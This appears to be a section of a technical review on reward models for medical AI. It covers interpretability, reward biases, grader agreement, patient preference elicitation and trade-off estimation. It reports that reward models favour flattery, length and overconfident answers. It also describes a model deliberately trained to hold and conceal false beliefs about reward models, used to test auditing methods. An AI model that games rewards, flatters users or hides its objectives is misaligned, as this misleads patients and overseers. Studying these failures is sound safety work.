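1. Convert both answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with about four active in each pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active, and ask it to describe what distinguishes the answers.
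4. Ask another language model to apply that description to 300 new pairs, and discard the feature if the results do not match its activity.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from the features and the difference in length.

The output is a list of features, such as "refuses the user's request", each with an estimated effect on how often an answer wins. The features predicted choices with a score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and the remaining third could contain a serious fault. The features describe the preference data, and a reward model trained on that data may have learned something different.

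Researchers interpret the reward model itself by training the autoencoder on its internal activations. An early attempt, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the features that most raised or lowered the reward given by a seven-billion-parameter model. The researchers then used those features to hand-write an answer that exploited the reward model. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label for a feature, because it tests whether the feature affects the score.

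Later designs make the features part of the reward model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), one feature with a positive association responds to calculation and programming, and another to privacy and respectful communication. In *SparseRM* (2025), only four of the ten most prominent features for a truthfulness dataset directly concerned whether a statement was correct. Another of the ten was labeled "Concluding or summarizing statements", which could apply equally to true and false answers. These examples come from general data, so they do not show which features a medical reward model would contain.

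A more direct method is to find the words that a reward model scores highest and lowest. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every entry in each model's vocabulary, which contained between about 128,000 and 256,000 words, word fragments and symbols. One model ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top, while another from the same developer favoured "freedom" and "opportunity".

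More worryingly, one model's lowest-scoring words included "pathologist" alongside slurs and words for killers, and both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear too often in the rejected answers of the training data. In five of the ten models, common words also scored higher after the analysis controlled for how positive the words were.

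Movva and colleagues object that it is unclear how these results extend to realistic questions. A medical version closer to real use could ask for the safest painkiller for a patient with kidney disease and rank every drug name. But tokenizers split many drug names into several tokens, so a search over single tokens would miss them.

An analyst can also ask a language model to summarise a preference dataset directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a dataset into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own autoencoder method and found that theirs identified at least 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. Both methods report associations, so a principle such as "prefer answers with headings" may describe a feature that the preferred answers happened to share, rather than the reason people preferred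 them.

It is hard to test whether tools of this kind can find a hidden fault in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which faults it has. In 2025, Anthropic built a model with a known fault. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they score recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. Further training taught it to hide these beliefs, and researchers then tried to discover its objectives. *Diff Mining* later examined the same model by looking at how fine-tuning changes the scores a model gives to possible next words. "Chocolate" stood out, as did "Kotlin", a programming language named in another of the false claims. The exercise tested detection methods, so it is not evidence that real reward models favour chocolate.

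### Length, formatting, confidence and flattery

Reward models favour some features that have little to do with the quality of an answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this by asking a language model to rewrite answers to increase one feature, such as length. They then had the model rewrite the results to undo the change, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, and the researchers compared their choices with those of reward models and of language models acting as judges.

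| Feature | Measured effect | Source | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer wording | Models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues | General |
| List format | Models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues | General |
| Flattering the user | Language-model judges chose it in 75–85% of pairs, people in about 50% | Bharadwaj and colleagues | General |
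| Headings, lists and bold type | Win rate 19 points higher | Movva and colleagues | General (LMArena) |
| Uncertainty or deflection | Win rate 14 points lower | Movva and colleagues | General (HH-RLHF) |
| Definitive, unqualified answer | Win rate 8 points higher | Movva and colleagues | General (Reddit) |
| Naming an item without analysis | Reward 7.3 points higher | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Medical |

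A large effect is not always an error. People liked lists too, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested vague wording or unnecessary jargon. Across all five features, reward model choices had a correlation of +0.36 with the amount of the feature, compared with −0.12 for human choices. The models relied heavily on patterns that were weak or that people did not share.

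The preference for confidence may be the most dangerous of these in medicine. When a patient describes chest pain without giving an age or history, a good doctor asks questions before explaining the pain. People who labelled the HH-RLHF dataset favoured direct advice over clarifying questions by 7 points. A medical assistant trained with a reward model fitted to such labels could learn to guess instead of asking for the missing information.

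These general results may not apply to medicine, because preferences vary widely between datasets. Jokes raised an answer's chance of being preferred on Reddit but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Users of LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena) strongly disliked refusals and often chose an unsafe answer instead. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 such examples, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. If a developer starts with a general reward model and adds medical examples, the model may therefore keep the preferences of people who were not thinking about medicine.

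The medical studies of rubrics show that models learn to add length and superficial content, but they do not isolate the effect of flattery or confident wording. To measure those effects, a developer could use the same rewriting test on medical answers and have physicians choose between the versions. For flattery, some of the questions could come from patients who propose a mistaken diagnosis of their own condition.

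### How far graders agree with physicians

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Each case was one criterion applied to one answer, usually judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, less than the roughly 35% expected if they had marked the same share of criteria as met (77%) at random.

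Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, so removing unusually harsh graders would barely reduce disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Fuller descriptions of the patient might reduce disagreement a little, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

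Model graders agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas report that both rates ranged from 55% to 75% in the original HealthBench study. The model in that study, GPT-4.1, had an F1 score of 0.71. This score measures accuracy, giving equal weight to "met" and "not met", and has a maximum of 1. Mahmoud and colleagues report scores of 0.79 to 0.81 for their three stronger models against human graders, although on different medical and scientific data.

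A model that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other can still be a less safe grader than a physician. Other physicians are unlikely to all repeat one physician's mistake, but a model may make the same mistake every time an answer has a certain form. Training then produces more answers of that form. On answers from an untrained model, Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge wrongly gave credit for only 10.3% of medical criteria. By the end of training, the stronger models rejected 65% of its new credits. The two percentages have different denominators, but it would have been hard to predict the second from the first.

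Benchmarks for medical reward models also use answers fixed in advance, but a model in training will produce new ones, so experts would need to grade a fresh sample as training proceeds. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) compares models' judgments with those of experts on 1,026 cases that combine text and images, covering 13 organs and eight hospital departments. It scores six aspects of quality separately, so a developer can see where a reward model is weak.

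### What rubrics omit about side effects and cost

A rubric can reward an answer for mentioning side effects without rewarding it for recommending the treatment with milder ones. In the running example, treatment A causes more severe side effects than B, but a criterion such as "explains the side effects of the treatment" gives equal credit to an answer that recommends A and one that recommends B, as long as each explains them. The weights, 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one, reflect how much a statement matters to the answer, not how much harm is acceptable for a given gain in survival.

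Unnecessary care can also harm patients. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, recommending an unwarranted high-risk test changed the summed reward by +0.3, less than a paraphrase did, because no criterion penalized it. A patient who followed the advice would face the test's risks and perhaps have to pay for it. Adding a penalty to the sum would help only partly, since a model could offset it by giving more advice that earns points. With ProRubric's failure clauses, the same edit lowered the score by 5.8 points, but a clause works only for harms that its writer anticipated.

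Price is harder to include. The four edits didn't vary it, so they don't show whether the reward would favour an expensive drug over an equally good cheap one. The judge reads only the conversation, which rarely says what a treatment costs or who pays for it. A rubric writer could supply those facts and require the cheaper of two equivalent drugs. If the more expensive drug is slightly better, the writer would also have to decide how much the improvement is worth.

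## Whose preferences the reward should match

A rubric writer who decides how much a slightly better drug is worth puts her own values into the reward. The patient, the treating doctor or the insurer might have picked a different figure, so a reward can match only the intentions of particular people. Developers often choose those people by default, when they recruit whoever is available to supply labels.

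The choice of whose preferences to match can change which treatment the reward recommends. In the running example, treatment A offers 5 more percentage points of survival than B, but causes 0.8 more severe side effects and costs $20,000 more. Suppose everyone gives survival a weight of 8. A doctor who gives side effects a weight of −0.4 and ignores cost prefers A by 0.08. A payer who uses the same weights but also subtracts 0.01 per thousand dollars prefers B by 0.12. A fully insured patient who gives side effects a weight of −1.0 prefers B by 0.40, because of the side effects rather than the cost.

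### Patients, clinicians, guideline panels and payers

The argument for matching the reward to the patient's preferences is that she lives with the result, and nobody else can say what an extra month is worth to her. Most patients also want to help decide. *Assessing patients' needs and preferences in the management of advanced colorectal cancer* cites a study of hospitalised patients with advanced cancer, in which 79% wanted to decide together with their physician and 9% mainly by themselves.

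Clinicians know better than patients what a treatment is likely to do. According to the review *Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer*, patients tend to overestimate the benefits of chemotherapy. In one study it covers, only a third of patients recognised that chemotherapy offered no chance of cure. Some patients also changed their minds about how they wanted to receive the drugs after experiencing chemotherapy. A doctor who has treated hundreds of people may anticipate this change.

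A guideline panel can weigh all the published evidence and defend its reasons in public. Its strongest advantage is consistency, since patients with the same illness should not receive different care just because they saw different doctors. The argument for using the payer's preferences is that money spent on one patient is not available for others, and neither the patient nor her doctor has much reason to consider that loss.

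These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the clinician's advantage is mostly in predicting outcomes, while the patient knows better how much those outcomes matter. Designers could therefore estimate a reward's probabilities from trials and clinical experience, take its weights on survival and side effects from the patient, and let whoever is responsible for the budget set the penalty for cost. But they would need a way to measure patients' weights.

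### Discrete choice experiments

Health economists usually measure such weights with a discrete choice experiment. *Patient preferences for pancreatic cancer treatment (PERSEUS)* explains the standard form. Researchers describe fictional treatments by their attributes, such as side effects, and give each attribute several levels, such as mild or moderate. Participants choose between two treatments. In PERSEUS they could also choose basic care, which relieves symptoms but does not extend life. Without that third option, a patient who wanted neither treatment would still have to pick one, and the analyst would count that choice as a preference.

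Yajima, Hata and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Preferences for Post‐Radical Cystectomy Treatment in Muscle‐Invasive Bladder Cancer*, used this method with Japanese patients whose bladders had been removed. They chose six attributes after a literature review and interviews: years free of disease, the risk of serious side effects, the risk of fatigue, how often the patient needs an infusion, the length of treatment and its annual cost. Each attribute had three levels, which gives 729 possible treatments and more than 265,000 pairs to compare. A computer program selected 36 pairs to estimate the weights as precisely as possible. Each patient compared 12 of these pairs and answered one check question.

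The analysis gives every level of every attribute a weight and adds up the weights for each treatment. The formula used for clinicians' recorded decisions then converts these totals into choice probabilities. With two options, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Yajima and colleagues used a version called the random parameter logit, in which weights can vary from patient to patient. Fitting it estimates the average of each weight and the spread of those that vary.

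Researchers build checks on the quality of answers into their surveys. One check offers a dominated option, a treatment that is worse in some respects and better in none. Yajima and colleagues excluded the four of their 105 patients who chose it. If the question had two options, a patient answering at random would avoid the dominated one half the time, so about four more such patients may remain among the other 101. Researchers can also repeat a question later in the survey. A changed answer suggests that the patient guessed or found the options almost equally good, although a consistent answer may only show that the patient remembers the first.

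The third check is for attributes that people ignore. A patient who always picks the option with the longest survival may care about nothing else, or may have stopped reading the other rows. If 30% of patients skip the cost row, the average weight on cost will be roughly 30% too small for those who read it. An analyst can ask people which rows they used, or fit a model in which some patients give an attribute a weight of zero.

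The results of the bladder cancer study take the form of exchange rates.

| Change in treatment | Disease-free years patients would give up to avoid it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of serious side effects 18% instead of 8% | 0.39 | 0.07 to 0.72 |
| Risk of serious side effects 72% instead of 8% | 1.92 | 1.15 to 2.68 |
| Risk of fatigue 37% instead of 12% | 0.48 | 0.16 to 0.81 |
| Annual cost ¥300,000 instead of ¥10,000 | 1.09 | 0.66 to 1.53 |
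| Annual cost ¥650,000 instead of ¥10,000 | 1.87 | 1.18 to 2.56 |

The first ¥290,000 of extra cost is worth 1.09 years, but the next ¥350,000 is worth only another 0.78 years. The intervals are wide, but the estimates suggest that a reward subtracting the same amount for each yen would fit these patients' preferences poorly.

Yajima and colleagues also calculated that patients would accept a 40-percentage-point increase in the risk of serious side effects for a second disease-free year, and a 33-point increase for a third. For fatigue, the same calculation gives an increase of 143 percentage points for two more years, although no risk can exceed 100%. The survey offered fatigue risks only between 12% and 37%, so this figure assumes that a linear trend continues far beyond the risks patients considered.

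Another common summary, relative importance, is easy to misread because each score depends on the range of levels that the researchers chose. Disease-free survival scored 30.3%, cost 27.7% and serious side effects 26.8%. A rough calculation from the exchange rates shows that dropping the highest price would cut the score for cost from about 27% to 18%, without any change in patients' values.

The sample also limits whose preferences the weights can represent. The median age was 75, and the study excluded anyone whose cancer had returned. The co-authors included employees of Ono Pharmaceutical and Bristol Myers Squibb, which sell a drug for this stage of the disease.

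A researcher can also ask people directly how much of one outcome would make up for another. Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998), in *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, described a patient expected to live four months without treatment and asked people with lung cancer how much extra survival would justify the side effects of chemotherapy. This method takes fewer questions, but respondents must name a number, which most people find harder than choosing between options.

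### How wording and the choice of respondents change the answers

A person's answer can change with how the same medical facts are presented. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery was substantially more attractive to all three groups when the researchers gave the probability of living instead of the probability of dying. Surgery was also more popular when they named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities.

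Physicians showed the effect too, so a developer can't avoid it by collecting labels from experts. Collecting more labels wouldn't help either if the wording stayed the same.

Correcting for wording afterwards is also hard. In the classic framing experiments, people avoid risk when they read about lives saved and accept it when they read about lives lost. *Numbers do not add up* points out that this pattern reverses in the choice between surgery and radiation, where more people choose the riskier treatment when the description mentions lives saved. Other medical choices, such as preventive behaviour, follow the classic pattern. A single adjustment would therefore push some answers in the wrong direction. It is safer to assign the wordings at random, estimate the exchange rate under each, and report both if they differ.

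The learned reward also depends on whose preferences are collected. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a choice experiment that described cholesterol-lowering drugs by six attributes. Patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, followed by how and how often they would take the drug. Providers ranked those last two attributes lowest. A reward learned from the providers could predict their choices very well and still give little weight to most of what the patients cared about.

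Healthy people are an imperfect substitute for patients. In *Nepalese Cancer Patients’ Willingness to Pay for Improved Quality of Life*, people with cancer were willing to pay at least 50,000 rupees more than people without it for most of the improvements offered. Patients also differ from one another. In the bladder cancer study, serious side effects had a relative importance of 36.7% among patients who had not received chemotherapy before surgery, compared with 23.4% among those who had. Yajima and colleagues suggest that fear of the unknown may explain this, but the groups could also differ in other ways.

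To separate these influences, a hospital could borrow a design from Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990), in *Attitudes to chemotherapy*. They questioned patients with cancer, matched people without it, cancer specialists, general practitioners and cancer nurses, and questioned half of the patients again three months after treatment began. The second round matters because a reward learned before treatment may no longer match what the same patients want after experiencing it.

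### What happens when conflicting labels are pooled

Most reward learning combines all raters' labels and ignores who gave each one. *PEBS* (2026) notes that the resulting reward fits an average rater who may not match any real person.

An example with three groups illustrates this. *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness* cites a study that found three groups among adults with cancer: one favoured life-extending treatment, one was willing to trade length of life for quality, and one favoured palliative care. Suppose each group compares an intensive chemotherapy with a gentler one, and its choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The numbers in this example are invented.

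| Group | Share of patients | Intensive treatment's lead | Share of the group choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours longer life | 45% | +1.0 | 73% |
| Willing to trade | 35% | +0.5 | 62% |
| Favours palliative care | 20% | −6.0 | 0.2% |

Across all groups, 55% of the labels favour the intensive treatment, so the pooled reward gives it a lead of 0.19. No group has that lead, and the average lead over all patients is −0.58, which favours the gentler treatment. The third group's strong aversion has little effect on the pooled share of labels, because its members are almost certain to choose the gentler treatment. If their aversion were half as strong, the share favouring the intensive treatment would rise by one percentage point.

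*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as a case of hidden context, meaning information that affects the labels but that the reward model never receives. Its example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less, which seriously harms the few who need it.

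A Bradley–Terry fit provably still ranks options by the share of comparisons they win when the labels come from people who disagree, provided every pair appears equally often. This rule is known in voting theory as the Borda count, and it has two awkward consequences for a hospital.

First, the ranking of two treatments can depend on whether a third is included. Suppose treatments are ranked by their average win rate, and 55% of judges prefer X to Y to Z, while 45% prefer Y to Z to X. When the judges compare only X and Y, X wins. When Z is included, X averages 55% because it wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival. Y wins 45% against X and 100% against Z, so it averages 72.5% and ranks first.

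Second, judges can gain by misreporting. If the 55% who like X pretend to prefer Z to Y, then Y's average falls to 45% and X comes first again. Specialists who wanted to protect their preferred treatment could do the same when labelling data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that no algorithm can always recover the average preference from comparisons, even with unlimited data, although the options are ranked correctly when disagreement affects them all in the same way. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes adding response times, assuming that people choose faster when they feel more strongly. In a hospital, however, a doctor might also answer quickly because they are tired or the record is short.

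The average may not be the right target either. It gives the most influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that every way of combining conflicting preferences imposes a value choice. It draws on Arrow's theorem, an economics result about the limits of voting rules, but concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not directly apply to reward learning.

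Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. In the simpler version, each option has an average μ and a spread σ, and

P(a preferred to b) = N[(μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)]

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents disagreement between people or contexts, so it need not shrink as data accumulate. A summary figure, r², gives the share of all variation in scores that comes from the options themselves. If the averages vary between treatments with a variance of 4, and opinions about a given treatment vary with a variance of 1, then r² is 4/5 = 0.8.

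They tested this on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others chose the less harmful. The model had an r² of 0.89 or 0.77 when trained on either half alone, but 0.53 when trained on both without labels showing which was which. The method therefore detected a conflict that the researchers knew was there, but they have not shown that it can find differences between patients in clinical data.

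A low r² also does not show whether disagreement comes from differing values, careless answers or a change of wording. The fitted distribution relies on assumptions too. If labels split evenly between two treatments, everyone may be indifferent, or two equal groups may have strong opposing preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels cannot identify the mix of preferences, and that researchers need rankings of three or more options. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method instead assumes a shape for the distribution and treats the scores of the two options as independent, although a patient who hates one intensive treatment will probably hate another. A wide spread is still a useful warning that a decision aid should ask the individual patient about their preferences before recommending anything.

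Even when two groups agree on an overall ranking, it still matters whose preferences the reward matches. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two pools of annotators ranked six language models in the same order, but their majority verdicts differed on 29.8% of items.

### Why recorded decisions may not show intentions

Researchers who learn a reward from treatment records do not choose whose preferences it reflects. Some of the recorded decisions also do not reflect goals that anyone would defend. A doctor may prescribe a drug out of habit. If a ward runs short of ventilators, its records will make its doctors seem to value ventilation less than they do. And if doctors give one group of patients less pain relief for the same pain, a reward fitted to their decisions can treat that group's pain as less important.

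*Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step method meant to remove poor decisions before learning the reward. The researchers used records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis from one Boston hospital, and grouped the patients' measurements into 200 states.

1. Fit a reward to all the clinicians' decisions by inverse reinforcement learning.
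2. Score each trajectory by how far, on average, its treatments fell short of the best treatment under that reward.
3. Discard the worst-scoring trajectories, half of them in the main analysis, and fit the reward again.

For low blood pressure, the share of trajectories discarded did not differ significantly by race. But clinicians' treatment of Black patients fell further short of the new reward's preferred treatment than their treatment of White patients did. The difference was 0.0098 on a reward scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.026). Bovenzi and colleagues conclude that Black patients would benefit more from consensus treatment. They found no such difference for sepsis, although they report it for sepsis in their introduction. They suggest that sepsis has clearer treatment guidelines, which leave less room for bias.

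The finding is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of harm. The difference is about half a percent of the scale, it comes from 349 Black patients, and the learned reward itself defines the benefit. The discarded trajectories also showed no association with death in hospital in either condition.

The method may also remove decisions that aren't poor. When it discards half of all trajectories, many of them must be fairly ordinary. If most doctors share a bias, the pruning could remove the decisions of the few who don't. There may also be no single consensus to find. Ireddy and Kovalchuk (2025), in *Simulation Modeling of Clinical Decision Making for Personalized Policy Identification*, fitted rewards to doctors' ratings of a diabetes decision aid and got different rewards for endocrinologists than for cardiologists and general physicians, although the three groups had only 12 doctors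 in total.

### Overrides, skill and payment contracts

*Learning from Disagreement* distinguishes five reasons why clinicians override recommendations: they know something that the record omits, disagree on the merits, lack time or staff, must follow a local protocol, or lack the skill to carry out the recommendation. Only disagreement on the merits should directly change the reward.

In the paper's main example, a system recommends a heart failure drug that guidelines support. An experienced internist accepts the recommendation, but a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. If enough clinicians refer patients instead of prescribing, a reward function fitted in the ordinary way will score the drug as a poor choice, and the system will stop recommending it. The paper calls this "suppression bias".

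The proposed remedy gives each clinician a skill score κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and weights that clinician's labels by β₀ + β₁κ. Suppose that 35 of 50 clinicians override the drug because they lack skill, and the 15 skilled ones accept it. If the unskilled labels count for 0.3 each and the skilled ones for 1, acceptance wins by 15 to 10.5. If the unskilled labels count for 0.5, the overrides still win, by 17.5 to 15. Whether the correction works therefore depends on the weights, and the paper gives no measured values for them.

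Estimating skill is harder still. The algorithm alternates between fitting the reward and scoring each clinician by how well that reward predicts her choices. An expert who disagrees with her colleagues for good reasons could therefore receive a low score, and her labels would then count for less. The paper proposes checking the reward against patients' outcomes, which requires careful correction for differences between patients. It also warns that once a system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so there are no new data that might show that stopping was a mistake.

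The payment contract is an input to the reward. Under fee-for-service, a clinic earns money from the referral to a cardiologist. Under a contract that pays for results, it does better by starting the drug promptly. Recording the contract helps an analyst tell financial pressure from medical judgment. But the paper also counts a clinician as less capable if her habits fit fee-for-service better than the results the contract pays for, so what looks like a measure of skill also reflects the payer's goals. The paper grew out of work with a live system at Altitude, the company that produced it, but it presents a framework and reports no test of its predictions.

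### Mixing community and physician feedback

Templin and colleagues make the balance between two groups explicit. Their method, PiPrO, processes two descriptions of the same case, one written from the community's point of view and one from the physician's. A small neural network scores each description, and a single number α sets the mix:

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

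With α = 0.7, a community score of 2 and a physician score of −1 combine to 1.1, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 0.75. The system learns α from feedback, and anyone can read each group's influence from its value.

Templin and colleagues generated 10,000 scenarios with a language model and simulated the feedback, so no patients or physicians took part in the test. They flipped some of the community's labels at random and biased the physicians' labels towards predicting that patients would take their medication. As intended, α moved towards the physicians when the community labels became noisier, and towards the community when the physicians became more biased.

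However, the learned mix was often not the most accurate one. Predictions were best with α between about 0.4 and 0.6, but when only one group's feedback was unreliable, α tended to move close to 0 or 1. The system had learned to match the feedback, which made its predictions somewhat less accurate.

The simulation also gave every case a correct answer, so the two groups could disagree only if one of them was wrong. A patient and a doctor who disagree about how much survival is worth giving up to avoid a side effect may both have their facts right. In that case, α can't be learned from a correct answer, and somebody has to choose it.

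## Measuring the trade-off between survival, side effects and cost

Once patients, clinicians or payers have chosen a trade-off, an analyst can check whether a learned reward follows it. The figure to check is the exchange rate, which is how much of one outcome the reward gives up for one unit of another. It is the ratio of two marginal rewards, the changes in score that come from small changes in each outcome. For survival S and severe side effects T,

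survival needed per side effect = −(∂R/∂T) / (∂R/∂S)

In the running example, R = 8S − 0.6T − 0.01C, so the marginal rewards are simply the weights.

| Trade | Calculation | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survival for one severe side effect | 0.6 / 8 | 7.5 percentage points |
| Money for one point of survival | 0.08 / 0.01 | $8,000 |
| Money for one severe side effect | 0.6 / 0.01 | $60,000 |

These rates convert the comparison between treatments A and B into dollars. A's 5 extra points of survival are worth $40,000, but its 0.8 extra side effects are equivalent to a loss of $48,000 and its price is $20,000 higher, so B is ahead by $28,000. This is the same result as B's lead of 0.28, but a doctor is much more likely to have an opinion about the dollar figure.

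Ratios like these don't depend on a reward's scale, so the review *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening* recommends them when studies differ in how consistently people answered. Squeezing the total score into a range from 0 to 100 doesn't change the ratios either, because it multiplies both marginal rewards by the same factor, but squeezing each hour's reward before adding the rewards up can change them.

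### Deciding whether a fitted rate differs from the intended one

Suppose a panel of patients and clinicians would accept one additional severe side effect for a gain of 2 to 4 points in survival, but the fitted reward requires a gain of 7.5 points. The analyst needs to know how much sampling error could have affected the 7.5-point estimate before concluding that the reward misrepresents the panel's preferences.

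Health economists have methods for this, and they carry over directly. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the Bradley–Terry model is a binary logit, the standard model of choice between two options. The commonest method is the delta method, which gives the ratio r an approximate standard error:

SE(r) = (1/w_S) × √[var(w_T) − 2r·cov(w_T, w_S) + r²·var(w_S)]

Here w_S is the weight on survival and w_T is the size of the penalty on side effects. If their standard errors are 1.6 and 0.12, with no covariance, the standard error of the ratio is 2.1 points and its 95% interval runs from 3.3 to 11.7. That interval overlaps the panel's range, so the analyst can't conclude that the reward's trade-off differs from it.

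The delta method always gives a symmetrical interval, but the uncertainty in a ratio is usually lopsided. Fieller's method allows for this. The genetics paper *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation* presents it as a test of whether the ratio equals a chosen value. To test the top of the panel's range, 4 points, the analyst computes 0.6 − 0.04 × 8 = 0.28 and divides by its standard error, 0.136. This gives 2.06, just above the usual cut-off of 1.96. The Fieller interval runs from 4.1 to 13.6 points, so it excludes the panel's range.

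The evidence is borderline when two reasonable methods disagree like this, so it makes sense to collect more labels. Four times as many labels would roughly halve the standard errors, and both intervals would then start above 5 points. The panel's range also has sampling error, which the comparison should include if the panel was small.

Two other methods rely on simulation. The Krinsky–Robb method draws many sets of weights from their estimated distribution and computes the ratio for each, while the bootstrap refits the reward to resampled data. *A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals for willingness to pay* (Hole, 2007) found that all four methods gave similar and reasonably accurate intervals in most of its simulations. The delta method was the most accurate with well-behaved data, and the bootstrap performed better with noisy data and a misspecified model. For clinical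 labels, the bootstrap should resample judges, keeping each judge's answers together, because answers from the same doctor tend to be similar.

Rates in dollars are often much less certain. If the cost weight of 0.010 has a standard error of 0.006, the data can't rule out a weight of zero. The delta method still gives a finite interval for the price of a side effect, from −$14,000 to $134,000. Fieller's method gives everything above about $24,000 and everything below about −$337,000. An interval in two pieces is a valid result, one of the three forms that *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization* lists for this method. If the analyst assumes that nobody wants higher costs, the negative piece drops out, leaving a minimum price but no maximum.

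### Finding the rate in a neural network

A neural network has no single weight on survival, so an analyst can't calculate the exchange rate between outcomes by dividing one weight by another. If the network takes predicted outcomes as inputs, the analyst can find the rate with an indifference search, which changes one outcome and then adjusts another until the reward returns to its original value.

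1. Choose a patient and record the score for one set of outcomes.
2. Worsen one outcome by an amount that a clinician would recognise, such as one more severe side effect.
3. Keep everything else fixed and improve a second outcome until the score returns to its original value.
4. Record the improvement, or record that no possible improvement was enough.
5. Repeat in the opposite direction, with smaller and larger changes, and for patients of different types.

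Suppose the network's scores follow 4 ln(S) − 0.6T − 0.01C, where S is the chance of survival, T is the number of side effects and C is the cost, but the analyst doesn't know this formula. For a patient with a 60% chance of survival, one more side effect lowers the score by 0.6. Raising survival to 65% restores only 0.32, while raising it to 70% restores slightly more than 0.6. Testing values in between shows that 69.7% offsets the side effect, an increase of 9.7 percentage points. Removing a side effect makes up for a loss of only 8.4 points, because the curve is steeper at lower survival.

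For a patient with a 20% chance of survival, the rate is 3.2 points. For a patient with a 90% chance, the search finds no rate, because even certain survival restores only 0.42. It does find an answer for a smaller change, where half an expected side effect requires 7.0 points. An average over all these patients would not describe any of them, so the analyst should report rates by type of patient.

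The narrowing in step 3 works only if the score keeps rising as the second outcome improves. If the score rises and then falls, several values may restore the original score, so plotting the whole range first is useful. A reward with strict priorities may have no finite trade-off rate. As with occlusion, the edited inputs should resemble real patients.

A rate that varies with severity may be what people intended. In this example, a patient near death should accept a side effect for a much smaller gain in survival, and many doctors would agree. Public payers also vary their rates on purpose. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which medicines to fund, allows higher prices for treatments for the most severe diseases.

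The trade-off may also vary because there is too little data, or because of inputs that should not affect it, such as the hospital or the patient's insurer. An analyst can check for the effect of such an input by comparing patients with the same prognosis who differ only in that input. It helps to ask the panel for its trade-off rates at two or three levels of severity before running the search, because people can justify almost any pattern after they see it.

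### Rewards based only on vital signs and doses

Many clinical rewards score blood pressure, lactate or a drug dose every few hours and don't include survival or side effects as inputs. The analyst therefore can't raise survival directly and see how the reward changes, and has to use simulated patients or patient records to find out what survival and harm usually accompany a high return.

An analyst can use a simulator to treat the same patients under several regimens and compare average returns with average outcomes. The following invented case has three regimens.

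| Regimen | Survival | Severe side effects | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower dose | 57% | 0.7 | 19.7 |
| Usual dose | 60% | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Higher dose | 64% | 1.6 | 20.2 |

Let b be the return associated with one point of survival and c the return lost with one side effect. Moving from the usual to the higher dose gives 4b − 0.6c = 0.2, and moving to the lower dose gives −3b + 0.3c = −0.3. The solution is b = 0.2 and c = 1.0, so one side effect offsets 5 points of survival.

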